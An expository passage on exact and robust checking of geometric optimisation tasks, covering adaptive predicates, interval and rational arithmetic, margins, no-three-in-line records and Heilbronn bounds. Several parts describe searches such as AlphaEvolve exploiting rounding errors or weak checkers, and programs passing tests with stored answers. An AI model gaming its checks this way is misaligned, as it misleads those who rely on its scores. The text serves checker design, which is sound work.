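*Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates* (Shewchuk, 1996) gives a test that returns the correct sign of a determinant for ordinary floating-point inputs. The test first computes the determinant in the ordinary way and compares its absolute value with a bound on the rounding error. If the absolute value is larger than the bound, the sign must be right. Otherwise the program computes a more accurate value and tries again. This is slower than the plain formula but usually much faster than always using exact arithmetic.

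For three points in the plane, the first bound is

(3u + 16u²) × (|first product| + |second product|).

In the worked example, both products are about 270.25, so the error bound is about 1,620u, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. The computed value, −512u, is smaller in magnitude than this bound, so its sign is unreliable. If p were (0.5, 0.6) instead, the determinant would be about 1.2 and the test would end at once.

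The next stage keeps the rounded differences but computes their products and the final subtraction exactly. In the example, this gives about −368u, which still has the wrong sign because the differences contain rounding errors. If the four initial subtractions had been exact, this stage would have given the correct sign. Shewchuk notes that exact differences are common in practice, since the points in a geometric test tend to lie close together compared with their distance from the origin.

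The third stage corrects for the errors in the subtractions. The first computed difference was 4u too small, the second 12u too small, the third 4u too large and the fourth 12u too large. To a very good approximation, the correction is

11.5 × 12u + 23.5 × 4u + 11.5 × 12u + 23.5 × 4u = 464u.

Adding it to −368u gives 96u, the true value. The remaining error is proportional to u² instead of u, which is far below 96u, so the program can return a positive sign. If this value were still too close to zero, a fourth stage would compute the determinant exactly. Shewchuk found that determinants reaching the fourth stage are nearly always zero.

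These stages can use ordinary doubles. When a computer adds or multiplies two doubles, the rounding error is itself a double, and a few further operations recover it. The program can therefore store an exact value as a sum of several doubles. For example, 2³⁰⁰ + 2⁻³⁰⁰ takes two doubles, while storing it as a single binary number would take at least 601 bits.

On a workstation of the time, the plain test took 0.15 microseconds for random points, and a test that always used exact arithmetic took 8.35. The adaptive test took 0.28 microseconds when it stopped at the first stage. In a triangulation of a million random points, all of the roughly 9.5 million orientation tests stopped there. The whole program, which included a similar test for circles, took about 8 per cent longer with adaptive tests than with plain ones. The adaptive tests saved less time on difficult inputs in three dimensions.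 For points near a sphere, the adaptive version took eleven times as long as the plain version. But when the points formed a slightly tilted cubic grid, the plain version never finished because a rounding error caused an infinite loop.

A checker can use existing code for the orientation and circle tests. *Adaptive Precision Floating-Point Arithmetic and Fast Robust Geometric Predicates* (Shewchuk, 1997, journal version) provides C programs for them in two and three dimensions, and the *robust* library, documented on Docs.rs, is a Rust port.

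The guarantee has two limits. Shewchuk doesn't expect the method to work well for determinants much larger than 5 × 5, so it is poorly suited to general-position tests in high dimensions. He also assumes that no intermediate value is too large or too small to store. The points (0, 0), (10⁻²⁰⁰, 0) and (0, 10⁻²⁰⁰) break this assumption. They form a right triangle whose determinant is 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, but the smallest positive double is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the product is rounded to zero and the program wrongly reports that the points are collinear.

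### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound that enclose the true value. To subtract [c, d] from [a, b], the program computes [a − d, b − c]. To multiply two intervals, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints as the new bounds. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval still contains the true result.

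In the worked example, q₁ − p₁ lies between 11.5 − 48u and 11.5 − 32u, the two doubles on either side of the true value. The same method puts the first product between 270.25 − 2048u and 270.25 − 1024u, and the second between 270.25 − 2560u and 270.25 − 1024u, so the determinant lies between −1024u and 1536u. This interval contains both the true value, 96u, and zero, so the sign is undecided, whereas ordinary arithmetic gave a wrong answer without any warning.

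A program can then repeat the calculation with more digits. Shewchuk describes such a method by Karasick, Lieber and Nackman for points with rational coordinates. It raises the precision until the interval either excludes zero or contains only zero.

For coordinates such as √2, repeating the calculation at higher precision may never settle whether three points are collinear. If the true determinant is zero, the interval narrows with each repetition but always contains zero and some non-zero numbers. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove that three points are not collinear, but in general it can't prove that they are. A checker that uses it for a general-position test should limit the precision and reject any triple that remains undecided.

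Intervals also tend to be wider than necessary, because interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a number as a separate unknown. If x lies in [1, 2], then x − x comes out as [−1, 1] instead of 0. Each coordinate of p occurs twice in the orientation formula, so some triples need more digits than the size of their determinant alone would require.

Intervals are useful for the score as well as for the validity tests. If a task asks for the largest possible value, the checker should report the lower end of the score's interval, because the submitted configuration's true score is guaranteed to be at least that high.

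### Exact evaluation of the submitted decimals

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding. Each decimal in a submission is a fraction, such as 1/10 for 0.1. Sums, differences and products of fractions are also fractions, so the determinant is exact, however small it is.

The checker must read the fractions from the submitted text. If it first converts the text to doubles, each decimal becomes the nearest double, which is usually a slightly different number. Kettner and colleagues point out that collinear points can become nearly collinear in this way. The points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) are an example. As fractions, they give

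1/10 × 9/10 − 3/10 × 3/10 = 0,

so they are collinear. But the doubles nearest to 0.1 and 0.9 are slightly too large and the one nearest to 0.3 is slightly too small. The exact determinant of the stored points is 2⁻⁵⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. An exact test on the stored values therefore correctly reports that they are not collinear, although the decimals are.

In Python, `Fraction("0.1")` gives 1/10, while `Fraction(0.1)` gives the exact value of the nearest double. Either can reasonably define the submitted point, but the task description should specify which one counts, and the checker should use the same numbers for the validity tests and the score. The checker should also limit the number of digits and the size of exponents, because a short entry like 1e-1000000000 turns into a fraction with a billion-digit denominator.

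Exact arithmetic is rarely too slow. The checker can multiply all coordinates by a power of ten and work with whole numbers, as with the integer determinants earlier.

Rational coordinates restrict which configurations a submission can describe. For example, no equilateral triangle in the plane has only rational coordinates. If one did, its orientation determinant would be rational, so its area and its squared side length would both be rational. But the area is √3/4 times the squared side length, so they cannot both be rational. A checker that required rational coordinates and three exactly equal distances would therefore reject every equilateral triangle in the plane.

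A counterexample for the equidistant polygon may also have irrational coordinates, and rounding them to decimals would usually destroy the exact equalities. A checker could accept algebraic numbers, such as expressions with square roots, and compare them exactly. But a numerical search produces decimals, so the checker has to use approximate equality during the search.

### Exactly non-flat or far enough from flat

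A rule such as "reject every triangle with area below 10⁻⁹" is often used for two purposes that need different tests. One is to reject triples that are collinear but appear not to be because of rounding. The other is to reject triples that are not collinear but are so close to it that other conditions in the task lose their meaning.

Exact arithmetic can determine whether points have collapsed exactly, without a threshold. An exact test accepts (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰), which form a triangle with area 10⁻³⁰⁰, because they are not collinear. This is the right answer if the task only requires points in general position.

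For the second job, the task needs a margin, meaning a minimum area, height or distance that every valid configuration must reach. For example, with s = 10⁻³⁰⁰ and enough decimals, the points of the twelve-point polygon are still distinct and in convex position, so an exact test accepts it. But the distances agree to almost 300 decimal places, so the polygon also passes any practical test for approximate equality. More exact validity tests don't help, since the weakness is in the approximate condition.

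These four triples show how the tests differ:

| Points | Exact test on the decimals | Plain test with doubles, rejecting only 0 | Margin: area at least 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| (0, 0), (10⁻²⁰⁰, 0), (0, 10⁻²⁰⁰) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| (0, 0), (0.001, 0), (0, 0.001) | accepts | accepts | rejects |

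The size of a margin should be based on the tolerance it protects. Careful clusters have an error of at most about 4.5s², so to exclude them the margin has to be larger than roughly the square root of the tolerance. Suppose the equidistance checker accepts relative errors up to 10⁻¹² and requires every side to be at least 10⁻⁹. Careful clusters with s = 10⁻⁷ have an error of at most about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so they pass both tests even though the margin is a thousand times the tolerance. With this tolerance, the margin has to be larger than roughly 10⁻⁶.

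A larger margin is safer against such tricks but excludes more valid configurations. A convex polygon of diameter 1 has a perimeter of at most π, so if every side must be at least 0.01, the polygon can have at most 314 vertices. A counterexample to Erdős's question with more vertices would fail the test, even if all its distances were exactly equal. For general position, a margin can be even more restrictive, since some constructions in the previous section need triangles smaller than any fixed threshold.

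If a task's other conditions are all exact, as in a test for collinear triples among integer points, a margin only removes valid answers. If some are approximate, the task needs a margin and should state it in the problem. The checker can still compare the area with the margin in exact arithmetic, so that rounding doesn't decide borderline cases. Dividing by the squared shortest side, as Georgiev and colleagues did, is a softer alternative that sets no minimum side but requires greater accuracy for polygons with short sides.

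### Cylinders that are almost parallel

A second problem from the AlphaEvolve experiments needed protection against near-collapse of directions rather than points. The problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch exactly when the distance between their axes is 2, so Georgiev and colleagues minimised the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs, which is zero only when every pair touches.

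If the axes pass through points a and b in the unit directions v and w, their distance is

|(b − a) · (v × w)| ÷ |v × w|.

In the formula for the distance between the axes, the denominator is the sine of the angle between them. The numerator is six times the volume of the tetrahedron with vertices a, a + v, b and b + w. When the axes are almost parallel, both numbers are close to zero, so rounding errors have a large effect on the quotient. At an angle of 10⁻¹², for example, a distance of 2 comes from dividing 2 × 10⁻¹² by 10⁻¹². An error of 10⁻¹⁵ in the numerator then changes the distance by 0.001.

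Two almost parallel axes can also be closest at a point very far away. If they are 10 apart sideways near the origin and converge at an angle of 10⁻¹² radians, they are closest about 10¹³ units from there. Georgiev and colleagues required all intersections to occur inside a cube with side 100, to stop AlphaEvolve from exploiting numerical errors with such cylinders. Axes that start 10 apart sideways can only meet within that cube if the angle between them is at least about 0.06 radians.

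The cube acts as a margin, but it could in principle reject a valid arrangement whose points of contact are too far apart. Such an arrangement can't be shrunk to fit because the radius is fixed at 1. The restriction did no harm for seven cylinders. Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai had already proven that seven can all touch one another, and AlphaEvolve reached a sum of squared errors of order 10⁻²³ in two hours, so no single distance was off by more than a few times 10⁻¹². Georgiev and colleagues consider this close enough to start a rigorous proof with techniques like those in the earlier work.

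With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the sum below 0.003. The paper describes this as a hint that seven is the maximum, and counting the unknowns also suggests this. Excluding movements of the whole arrangement, n cylinders have 4n − 6 free parameters and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 conditions. Seven cylinders have 22 parameters and 21 conditions, but eight have 26 parameters and 28 conditions. Neither argument is a proof, and the search covered only arrangements in which the cylinders touch inside the cube.

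An exact test, such as counting the touching pairs in each arrangement, would have been a poor guide for this search. A small movement rarely makes two cylinders touch exactly, so the count would have missed most improvements. The paper reports that the continuous score made optimization faster and more successful.

### Incidences between points and lines

Georgiev and colleagues used exact arithmetic for the problem of maximizing incidences between n points and m lines. Floating-point arithmetic can't reliably determine whether a point lies on a line, and allowing a tolerance would reward collapsed configurations. For example, with a tolerance of 10⁻¹², 100 distinct points within 10⁻¹³ of the origin and 100 distinct lines through the origin would count as 10,000 incidences. By the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem, the true maximum is at most a constant times (n^(2/3) × m^(2/3) + n + m), and the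 expression in parentheses is about 660 here.

In their first experiments, they therefore allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slope and intercept. Multiplying the equation of such a line by a common denominator makes its coefficients integers, so the checker can test each incidence exactly. Clustering points doesn't help, because distinct integer points are at least 1 apart and the checker doesn't count near misses. AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points with lines chosen to pass through as many of them as possible.

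Integer coordinates allow the same incidences as rational ones, since multiplying all coordinates by a common denominator preserves every incidence. Some arrangements of points and lines require irrational coordinates, however, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that these can't exist on the integer lattice. Some known constructions with nearly the maximum number of incidences also use grids built from other number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 with integers a and b.

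A checker could handle such a system exactly by storing each number as the pair (a, b). Products follow from

(a + b√2)(c + d√2) = (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)√2,

and a number is zero only if both a and b are zero. The author of the task would have to choose the number system in advance, and the search would still miss any arrangement that needs a different one.

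## No-three-in-line sets: when the condition is the whole problem

The no-three-in-line problem, which goes back to a chessboard puzzle that Henry Dudeney published in 1917, is to find the largest number of points that can be placed in an n × n grid with no three on a line. The score is the number of points, so without a collinearity test the full grid would win with n² points, even though every row breaks the rule once n is at least 3. On an integer grid, the test is exact and needs no tolerance, so the checker only has to apply it to every triple of points.

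### Bounds, a prediction and the current record

Each of the n rows can hold at most two points, so a valid set has at most 2n. Nobody knows whether 2n is possible for large grids. Erdős showed that about n points always fit. Hall, Jackson, Sudbery and Wild improved this to about 1.5n in 1975, which is still the best general lower bound according to *No-Three-in-Line Problem*, a Universität Bielefeld page that tracks the records.

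Their construction uses the points with xy ≡ k modulo a prime p, where k is not a multiple of p. Substituting the equation of a line into this condition gives a polynomial of degree at most 2, which has at most two roots modulo p, so no line contains three of the p − 1 points in a p × p grid. In a grid of side 2p, the pattern repeats four times, giving 4(p − 1) points. A suitable subset of 3(p − 1) points, about 1.5 times the side of the grid, has no three in line.

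Guy and Kelly predicted in 1968 that large grids hold fewer than 2n points. Their argument, which Prellberg (2026), in *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem*, sets out, treats the triples in a random set as if they were independent of one another. An n × n grid contains about (3/π²) n⁴ ln n collinear triples. The expected number of valid sets with λn points is then roughly

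exp((λ − 3λ³/π²) n ln n).

The first term comes from the number of ways to choose the points, and the second from the chance that no triple is collinear. The exponent turns negative when λ exceeds π/√3, so the predicted maximum is about 1.814n. Guy and Kelly originally gave 1.874n, but Gabor Ellmann found an error in their argument in 2004. Voutier explains the error and its correction in *On the Guy-Kelly Conjecture for the No-Three-In-Line Problem* (2026).

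The independence assumption is a weak point. Prellberg notes that the same estimate predicts less than one solution with half-turn symmetry, yet such solutions exist. In *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems*, Kudriashov (2026) shows that for n = 20 the estimate predicts about 7 trillion sets of 40 points, but an exact count finds only 941,580. Kudriashov could not determine whether errors of this kind change the constant for large n. Other mathematicians have suggested maxima of about 1.5n or 2n, according to *No-(k+1)-in-line problem for k ≥ 3* (2026). That paper proves that kn points are possible when each line may hold up to k points and k is at least 3, but the proof does not cover k = 2, the no-three-in-line case.

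For moderate n, computer searches keep finding sets that reach the upper bound:

| Date | Grid sizes with a 2n-point set |
|---|---|
| 1998 | n up to 46, and 48, 50, 52 |
| February 2026 | n up to 60 |
| June 2026 | n up to 70 |
| 29 October 2026 | n up to 78, except 75 and 77 |

The first row is Achim Flammenkamp's work, and the second is Prellberg's. *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the third row, to which Marijn Heule contributed the cases n = 65, 67, 69 and 70. The last row comes from MathWorld's *No Three in a Line Problem*, which credits Prellberg with a set of 156 points for n = 78.

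Prellberg's February search required the set to look the same after a quarter turn (with an exception on the diagonals for odd n). For n = 60, this reduces the yes-or-no choices from 3,600 to 900. A failed search of this kind proves nothing about the maximum. Prellberg found no solution for n = 61 or 62 within 10⁷ seconds, but solutions for both were known by June.

None of these records improves the bound of 1.5n for large grids. Epoch AI's *The No-Three-in-Line Problem* asks for an infinite family of sets that does. Running a submitted program on a few grid sizes can't show that it produces such a family. A valid set stays valid in a larger grid, so a 216-point set that Zhang and colleagues found for n = 119 has more than 1.5n points for every n from 119 to 143. A program could pass any test in that range by returning this stored set.

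### A complete check

For a single grid, a short Python function is enough. It takes a list of coordinate pairs, stored as tuples:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def score(points, n):
    for x, y in points:
        if type(x) is not int or type(y) is not int:
            return None
        if not (0 <= x < n and 0 <= y < n):
            return None
    if len(set(points)) != len(points):
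        return None
    for p, q, r in combinations(points, 3):
        if (q[0]-p[0])*(r[1]-p[1]) == (q[1]-p[1])*(r[0]-p[0]):
            return None
    return len(points)
```

The last condition compares the two products in the orientation determinant, also called the cross product, without division, so vertical lines need no special case. For (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), both products are 4, so the function rejects the set. For Prellberg's 156 points, the function tests 620,620 triples, and no product exceeds 77² = 5,929. A set this small doesn't need the faster direction method from the section on general position.

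### Faults that let invalid sets through

A common shortcut is to test only rows, columns and diagonals. This misses (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. The error is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on small grids. Prellberg's model has one constraint for each line that contains at least three grid points. The 8 such lines for n = 3 and the 14 for n = 4 are all rows, columns or diagonals. The shortcut tests 20 of the 32 lines for n = 5 and 350 of the 546,354 for n = 60.

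The shortcut could even produce a false record for n = 77, one of the two sizes below 78 without a known 2n-point set. For i = 0, 1, …, 76, take the points

(i, 2i mod 77) and (i, (2i + 1) mod 77).

Each of the two families has exactly one point in every row and column. It also has at most one on every diagonal, because neither 2i − i = i nor 2i + i = 3i repeats a value modulo 77. Together they give 154 = 2 × 77 points, with at most two on any row, column or diagonal. But 39 of them lie on the line y = 2x. The score of 154 doesn't exceed the upper bound, so it gives no reason for suspicion on its own.

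Duplicates inflate the score when a program converts the list to a set before the collinearity test but returns the length of the original list. One point repeated a thousand times then scores 1,000. The loop over triples in the function above would reject that list even without the separate test for duplicates, but it would accept a list consisting of just two copies of one point.

Without a range test, the points (i, i²) pass as a valid set of any size. Testing for 0 ≤ x ≤ n instead of 0 ≤ x < n adds a row and a column, which may allow 2n + 2 points. If non-integer coordinates are accepted, a circle inside the square provides any number of points with no three on a line. Rejecting every list with more than 2n entries would exclude the oversized sets in all these cases, but it would not catch the set for n = 77.

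Exact counts are a good test of the checker. Universität Bielefeld's *Number of Solutions of the No_Three_in_Line Problem on Small Grids* gives 11 valid sets of 8 points for n = 4 and 32 valid sets of 10 points for n = 5, counting rotations and reflections separately. A correct checker must accept exactly 11 of the 12,870 ways to choose 8 cells from 16, and 32 of the 3,268,760 ways to choose 10 from 25. The shortcut passes for n = 4 but fails for n = 5, because the construction for n = 77 also works there and gives an invalid set that the shortcut accepts.

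### How large a penalty must be

Instead of rejecting an invalid set outright, a checker can guide the search with a graded penalty:

score = number of points − c × number of collinear triples.

If c is too small, invalid sets win. The full 3 × 3 grid has 9 points and 8 collinear triples. With c = 0.3 it scores 9 − 2.4 = 6.6, although the true maximum is 6. Removing the centre makes the score higher still:

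| Set in the 3 × 3 grid | Points | Triples | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 9 | 8 | 6.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Without the centre | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Without the centre and one corner | 7 | 2 | 6.4 | 6 | 5 |
| Largest valid set | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A penalty of c ≥ 1 is safe on every grid. Suppose a set has m points and t collinear triples, and let M be the size of the largest valid set. Delete one point from each triple. This removes at most t points, and no collinear triple survives, because every original triple has lost a point and deletion creates no new ones. The remaining set is valid and has at least m − t points, so m − t ≤ M. When c ≥ 1,

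score = m − ct ≤ m − t ≤ M.

With c = 1, an invalid set can tie with the best valid one. For example, on a board with a single row of three cells, all three points score 3 − 1 = 2, the same as any two of them. If c is above 1, every invalid set scores less than M.

On grids where 2n points are possible, c ≥ 1/2 is already enough. A set of 2n + e points has at least e collinear triples in its rows, because a row with r ≥ 3 points contains at least r − 2 triples. The same is true of its columns, so its score is at most 2n + e − 2ec, which is no more than 2n. But this argument fails if Guy and Kelly are right about large grids. If the maximum were 2n − 1, a set of 2n points with one collinear triple would score 2n − c, which exceeds the maximum for any c below 1.

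The proof for c ≥ 1 also depends on what the penalty counts. If it counts lines with more than two points rather than collinear triples, a row of ten points incurs only one penalty, even though eight points must be removed to make the row valid. Duplicates and points off the grid must be rejected outright because the proof assumes distinct grid points.

A safe penalty ensures that the highest possible score equals the size of the largest valid set, but a lower score can come from an invalid set. With c = 1, a score of 21 could come from 21 valid points or from 22 points with one collinear triple. To distinguish these cases, the checker can delete points as in the proof and report the size of the remaining set.

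### Searches that can break the rule and searches that cannot

*Three Methods, One Problem* (Ramanathan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of searching for no-three-in-line sets on an Apple M2 computer. The first, integer linear programming, gives each cell a variable that is 0 or 1 and limits the sum along every line to 2. The commercial solver Gurobi then looks for the largest total.

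The second method was PatternBoost, which alternates between a simple search and a small language model. The search built 20,000 starting sets by repeatedly adding the point that left the most cells available. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model trained on the best sets and proposed 20,000 new ones, which the search then completed.

The third was reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. An agent placed one point at a time over 10 million training steps. It received a reward of 1 for a valid placement and lost 10 for one that created a collinear triple. Reaching 2n points earned 100 if the set was valid and 10 if it wasn't.

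| Grid | Integer programming | PatternBoost | PPO | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 × 11 | – | – | 22, invalid | 22 |
| 14 × 14 | 28 | 28 | – | 28 |
| 15 × 15 | 30 | 29 | – | 30 |
| 19 × 19 | 38 | – | – | 38 |

PatternBoost's failure was milder than PPO's. Its result for n = 15 was one point short but valid, because the simple search adds points only in permitted cells. On the 11 × 11 grid, PPO placed all 22 points but broke the rule once. By the argument above, the penalty of 10 was more than large enough to keep the reward from favouring invalid sets. But the task made violations hard to avoid, because an episode ended only at 2n points and the agent could choose any empty cell, so an agent with no valid cell left had to break the rule. Removing the offending point would have left 21 valid ones.

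These grids are far smaller than those Flammenkamp had solved by 1998, so the study compares methods under a modest computing budget and sets no records. Its estimate of the difficulty also needs correcting, because Ramanathan and colleagues give the number of line constraints as order n³. Their own counts, 5,524 for n = 19 and 6,778 for n = 20, fit a formula that Prellberg quotes, 5n⁴/(12π²), which gives about 5,500 and 6,750.

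Zhang and colleagues' program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible placements and evaluates each branch by completing it at random many times. After each placement, the program crosses out every cell on the lines through the new point and each earlier one, so it can't make an invalid placement. This takes order n² steps, while retesting all the cells would take order n³. The program also tries to place four points at once, related by quarter turns, and places a single point if the four would break the rule.

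Their comparison of versions, with 20 runs each, shows how much each idea contributed:

| Version | Average points, n = 50 | Average time, n = 50 | Average points, n = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any empty cell allowed | 45.0 | 202 s | 64.8 |
| Valid cells only, recomputed each time | 86.7 | 6,422 s | 119.2 |
| Valid cells only, updated | 86.2 | 3,946 s | 119.2 |
| With symmetry | 90.2 | 875 s | 124.8 |
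| Final version | 89.8 | 775 s | 124.3 |

Restricting the search to valid cells nearly doubled the size of the sets. In the first version, random completions soon hit an invalid placement and stopped. The final version's sets were still well below the maximum size, which is 100 for n = 50 and 140 for n = 70.

With one processor core and up to 14 days per run, the program found sets of roughly 1.8n points for every n from 82 to 119. The largest, with 216 points for n = 119, has a ratio of 1.815, close to Guy and Kelly's 1.814. That agreement is weak evidence for the prediction, because the program also finds fewer than 2n points on grids where 2n are possible. Guy and Kelly's estimate doesn't rule out 2n points until n = 493. Some of these results have also been beaten, because Prellberg's set of 156 points for n = 78 fits into any larger grid and exceeds 1.8n up to n = 86.

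### Exact values in the cube

The problem has two versions in an n × n × n grid. One forbids three collinear points and the other forbids four coplanar points. In the first version, each of the n² vertical columns can hold at most two points, so the maximum is at most 2n². Kudriashov reports these exact values:

| n | Maximum | 2n² | Basis for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | the bound 2n² |
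| 3 | 16 | 18 | exhaustive search and a SAT solver |
| 4 | 28 | 32 | exhaustive search and a SAT solver |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | two SAT solvers |
| 6 | 64 | 72 | one SAT solver |

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true. Here the formula states that the cube contains a set of a given size with no three points in line. If the solver finds a solution for 64 points and proves there is none for 65, the maximum is 64. For n from 7 to 11, Kudriashov gives only lower bounds: 73, 94, 116, 138 and 164.

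*No three in line, 3D* (Pegg, 2026), posted in June, gives the values for n = 2, 3 and 4 and a range of 40 to 45 for n = 5. Kudriashov's later values agree with these. The formula 2n² − 2n + 4 matches the maximum for n = 2, 3, 4 and 6 but not for n = 5, where it gives 44, so extrapolating from the smaller cases would have given a wrong answer.

Kudriashov divides the proof into three links, each with its own check:

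1. The formula must match the geometry. One program listed all triples that the formula forbids and compared them with the triples whose cross product is zero. There are 376 for n = 4 and 1,858 for n = 5, and the two lists agreed.
2. The formula for the larger size must have no solution. For this, the solver can write out a proof, called a certificate, which a separate program checks step by step.
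3. The set that gives the lower bound must be valid. A program that shares no code with the search tested every triple with integer arithmetic. For the 64 points in the cube with n = 6, that meant 41,664 triples.

The first link matters because a certificate shows only that the formula has no solution. If the formula wrongly forbade a valid triple, the solver could correctly prove there is no solution even though a larger valid set exists. The lower bound needs only the third link, because that test uses the geometric definition directly.

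Before trusting a program that rechecks sets, Kudriashov required it to reject a deliberately corrupted set. This test catches a checker that accepts everything, for example because its loop never runs, but one corrupted set can't reveal every fault. A program that tests only rows, columns and diagonals would still reject a set with three points in one row. A better test would include one bad set for each kind of error, such as three points on a line of slope 2, a duplicate point and a point outside the grid.

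The upper bound for n = 6 is the least secure of the exact values. The full problem was too hard for a single run, so Kudriashov split it by the contents of two columns. Each column of six cells can hold zero, one or two points, so there are 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 possibilities per column and 22² = 484 pieces in total. Another program confirmed that every piece had an explicit answer, counting missing or interrupted runs as failures. But only one solver has been run on all these pieces. Their certificates run to tens of gigabytes and aren't stored with the paper, so readers would have to regenerate them. For n = 5, a second solver of a different design also solved all 256 pieces.

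In the version that forbids four coplanar points, each horizontal layer can hold at most three points, so a set can have at most 3n. Exhaustive searches have established maxima of 13 for n = 5 and 16 for n = 6. For larger cubes, Kudriashov improves four lower bounds, including one from 30 to 31 points for n = 12. For n = 17, his best set has 38 points, fewer than the 42 from a 2016 programming contest. The contest's server checked the scores, but the organisers did not publish the sets, so outsiders can recheck only Kudriashov's result.

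Kudriashov discloses that autonomous AI agents, running Anthropic's Claude, produced the searches, programs and text under his direction. In each part, one agent searched and another verified the results without reading the first agent's code. The paper also lists claims he had to withdraw. An earlier version stated that no bounds had been published beyond n = 8 for the coplanar problem, but a comment on the database page it cited listed nine. Another version included two counts from a different problem.

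Given this history, the results that outsiders can recompute deserve more trust than the surrounding prose. The lower bounds are safest, because anyone can test the published points in seconds. Upper bounds need more care, because two programs without shared code can still rest on the same misunderstanding, especially if the same AI model wrote both. The agents' review also caught an unverified step that removed supposedly equivalent arrangements from a search. According to Kudriashov, no certificate, recheck of a set or count of the pieces would have revealed that error.

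## Heilbronn problems: when the score is itself a collapse test

The Heilbronn problem asks for n points whose smallest triangle has the largest possible area. The score is the area of that smallest triangle, so a collinear triple or a repeated point reduces it to zero without a separate test. A no-three-in-line checker does need a separate collinearity test, because its score only counts points.

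Georgiev and colleagues worked on both versions of the problem introduced in the first section. The fixed-region version divides the smallest triangle area by the area of a given convex region containing all the points, while the hull-normalised version divides it by the area of the points' convex hull.

In a square, the best possible score is 1/2 for three or four points, √3/9 (about 0.192) for five and 1/8 for six. In the hull-normalised version, the best score is 1/6 for six points, which a regular hexagon reaches, and 1/9 for seven.

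The two versions can have different optimal configurations. The hull of the best five-point set in the square covers about 72 per cent of the square, so its hull-normalised score is about 0.268. A regular pentagon scores higher, at about 0.276, but no stretched or tilted copy of it is optimal in the square.

### How large the smallest triangle can be

The score has a simple upper bound for every n. The convex hull can be cut into non-overlapping triangles that use every point as a corner. There are at least n − 2 of them, so the smallest has at most 1/(n − 2) of the hull's area. For 11 points, the score therefore can't exceed 1/9 in either version.

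In the other direction, the section on simplex volume used the points (i, i²), which guarantee a smallest area of at least 1/(2n³) in the unit square. Paul Erdős improved this by reducing the second coordinate modulo a prime. Choose a prime p between n and 2n and take the points

(i, i² mod p), for i = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

For three of the original points, with i, j and k all different, the orientation determinant is

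(j − i)(k² − i²) − (j² − i²)(k − i) = (j − i)(k − i)(k − j).

Reducing the second coordinates modulo p changes the determinant only by a multiple of p. None of the three factors on the right is a multiple of p, so neither is their product. The new determinant is therefore a nonzero integer, and each triangle has area at least 1/2. All coordinates are now below p, so dividing them by p fits the points into the unit square and leaves every triangle with area at least 1/(2p²), which is at least 1/(8n²). The same bound holds for any n of the p points.

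When p = 7, for example, the points for i = 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 2). Their determinant is 1 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −5. The formula gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which differs from −5 by 7.

The construction is far from optimal for small n. With p = 11, the coordinates run from 0 to 10, so dividing them by 10 fits the points in the unit square and guarantees that every triangle has area at least 1/200 = 0.005. In the best-known set of 11 points in the square, found by Michael Goldberg, the smallest triangle has area 1/27, or about 0.037.

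Heilbronn conjectured that the smallest triangle formed by n points could never have area greater than a constant times 1/n². Komlós, Pintz and Szemerédi disproved this in 1982 by showing that some sets have a smallest triangle with area of order (log n)/n². Their probabilistic argument didn't construct such a set, but in 2000 Bertram-Kretzberg, Hofmeister and Lefmann gave a polynomial-time algorithm that does.

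The upper bounds have come down more slowly:

| Date | Authors | Upper bound on the smallest area, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Roth | 1/(n √(log log n)) |
| Early 1970s | Schmidt | 1/(n √(log n)) |
| 1970s | Roth | about n^(−1.117) |
| 1981 | Komlós, Pintz and Szemerédi | n^(−8/7 + o(1)) |
| 2023 | Cohen, Pohoata and Zakharov | n^(−8/7 − 1/2000) |
| 2024 | Cohen, Pohoata and Zakharov | n^(−7/6 + o(1)) |

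Recent papers disagree about which of the last two bounds is stronger. Cohen, Pohoata and Zakharov proved an exponent of about 1.1434 in *A new upper bound for the Heilbronn triangle problem* (2023) and 7/6, about 1.1667, in *Lower bounds for incidences* (2024), which lists the 2023 result as a predecessor. The larger exponent gives the stronger bound. Sudermann-Merx calls the 2023 bound the strongest known but cites the 2024 paper for it. Georgiev and colleagues give the newer exponent but omit the o(1).

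The new exponent, 7/6, is the sum of 1/2 and 2/3. Any n points in the unit square include about n/4 separate pairs whose members are at most 20/√n apart. By the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues, a point from one of these pairs lies within roughly n^(−2/3) of the line through another pair. These three points form a triangle with a base of order n^(−1/2) and a height of order n^(−2/3), so its area is of order n^(−7/6).

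A checker can't use these results to catch a false score for 11 points, because they hold only up to unspecified constants or for sufficiently large n. The bound 1/(n − 2) is much weaker but holds for every n.

### Fixed region: every triple must count

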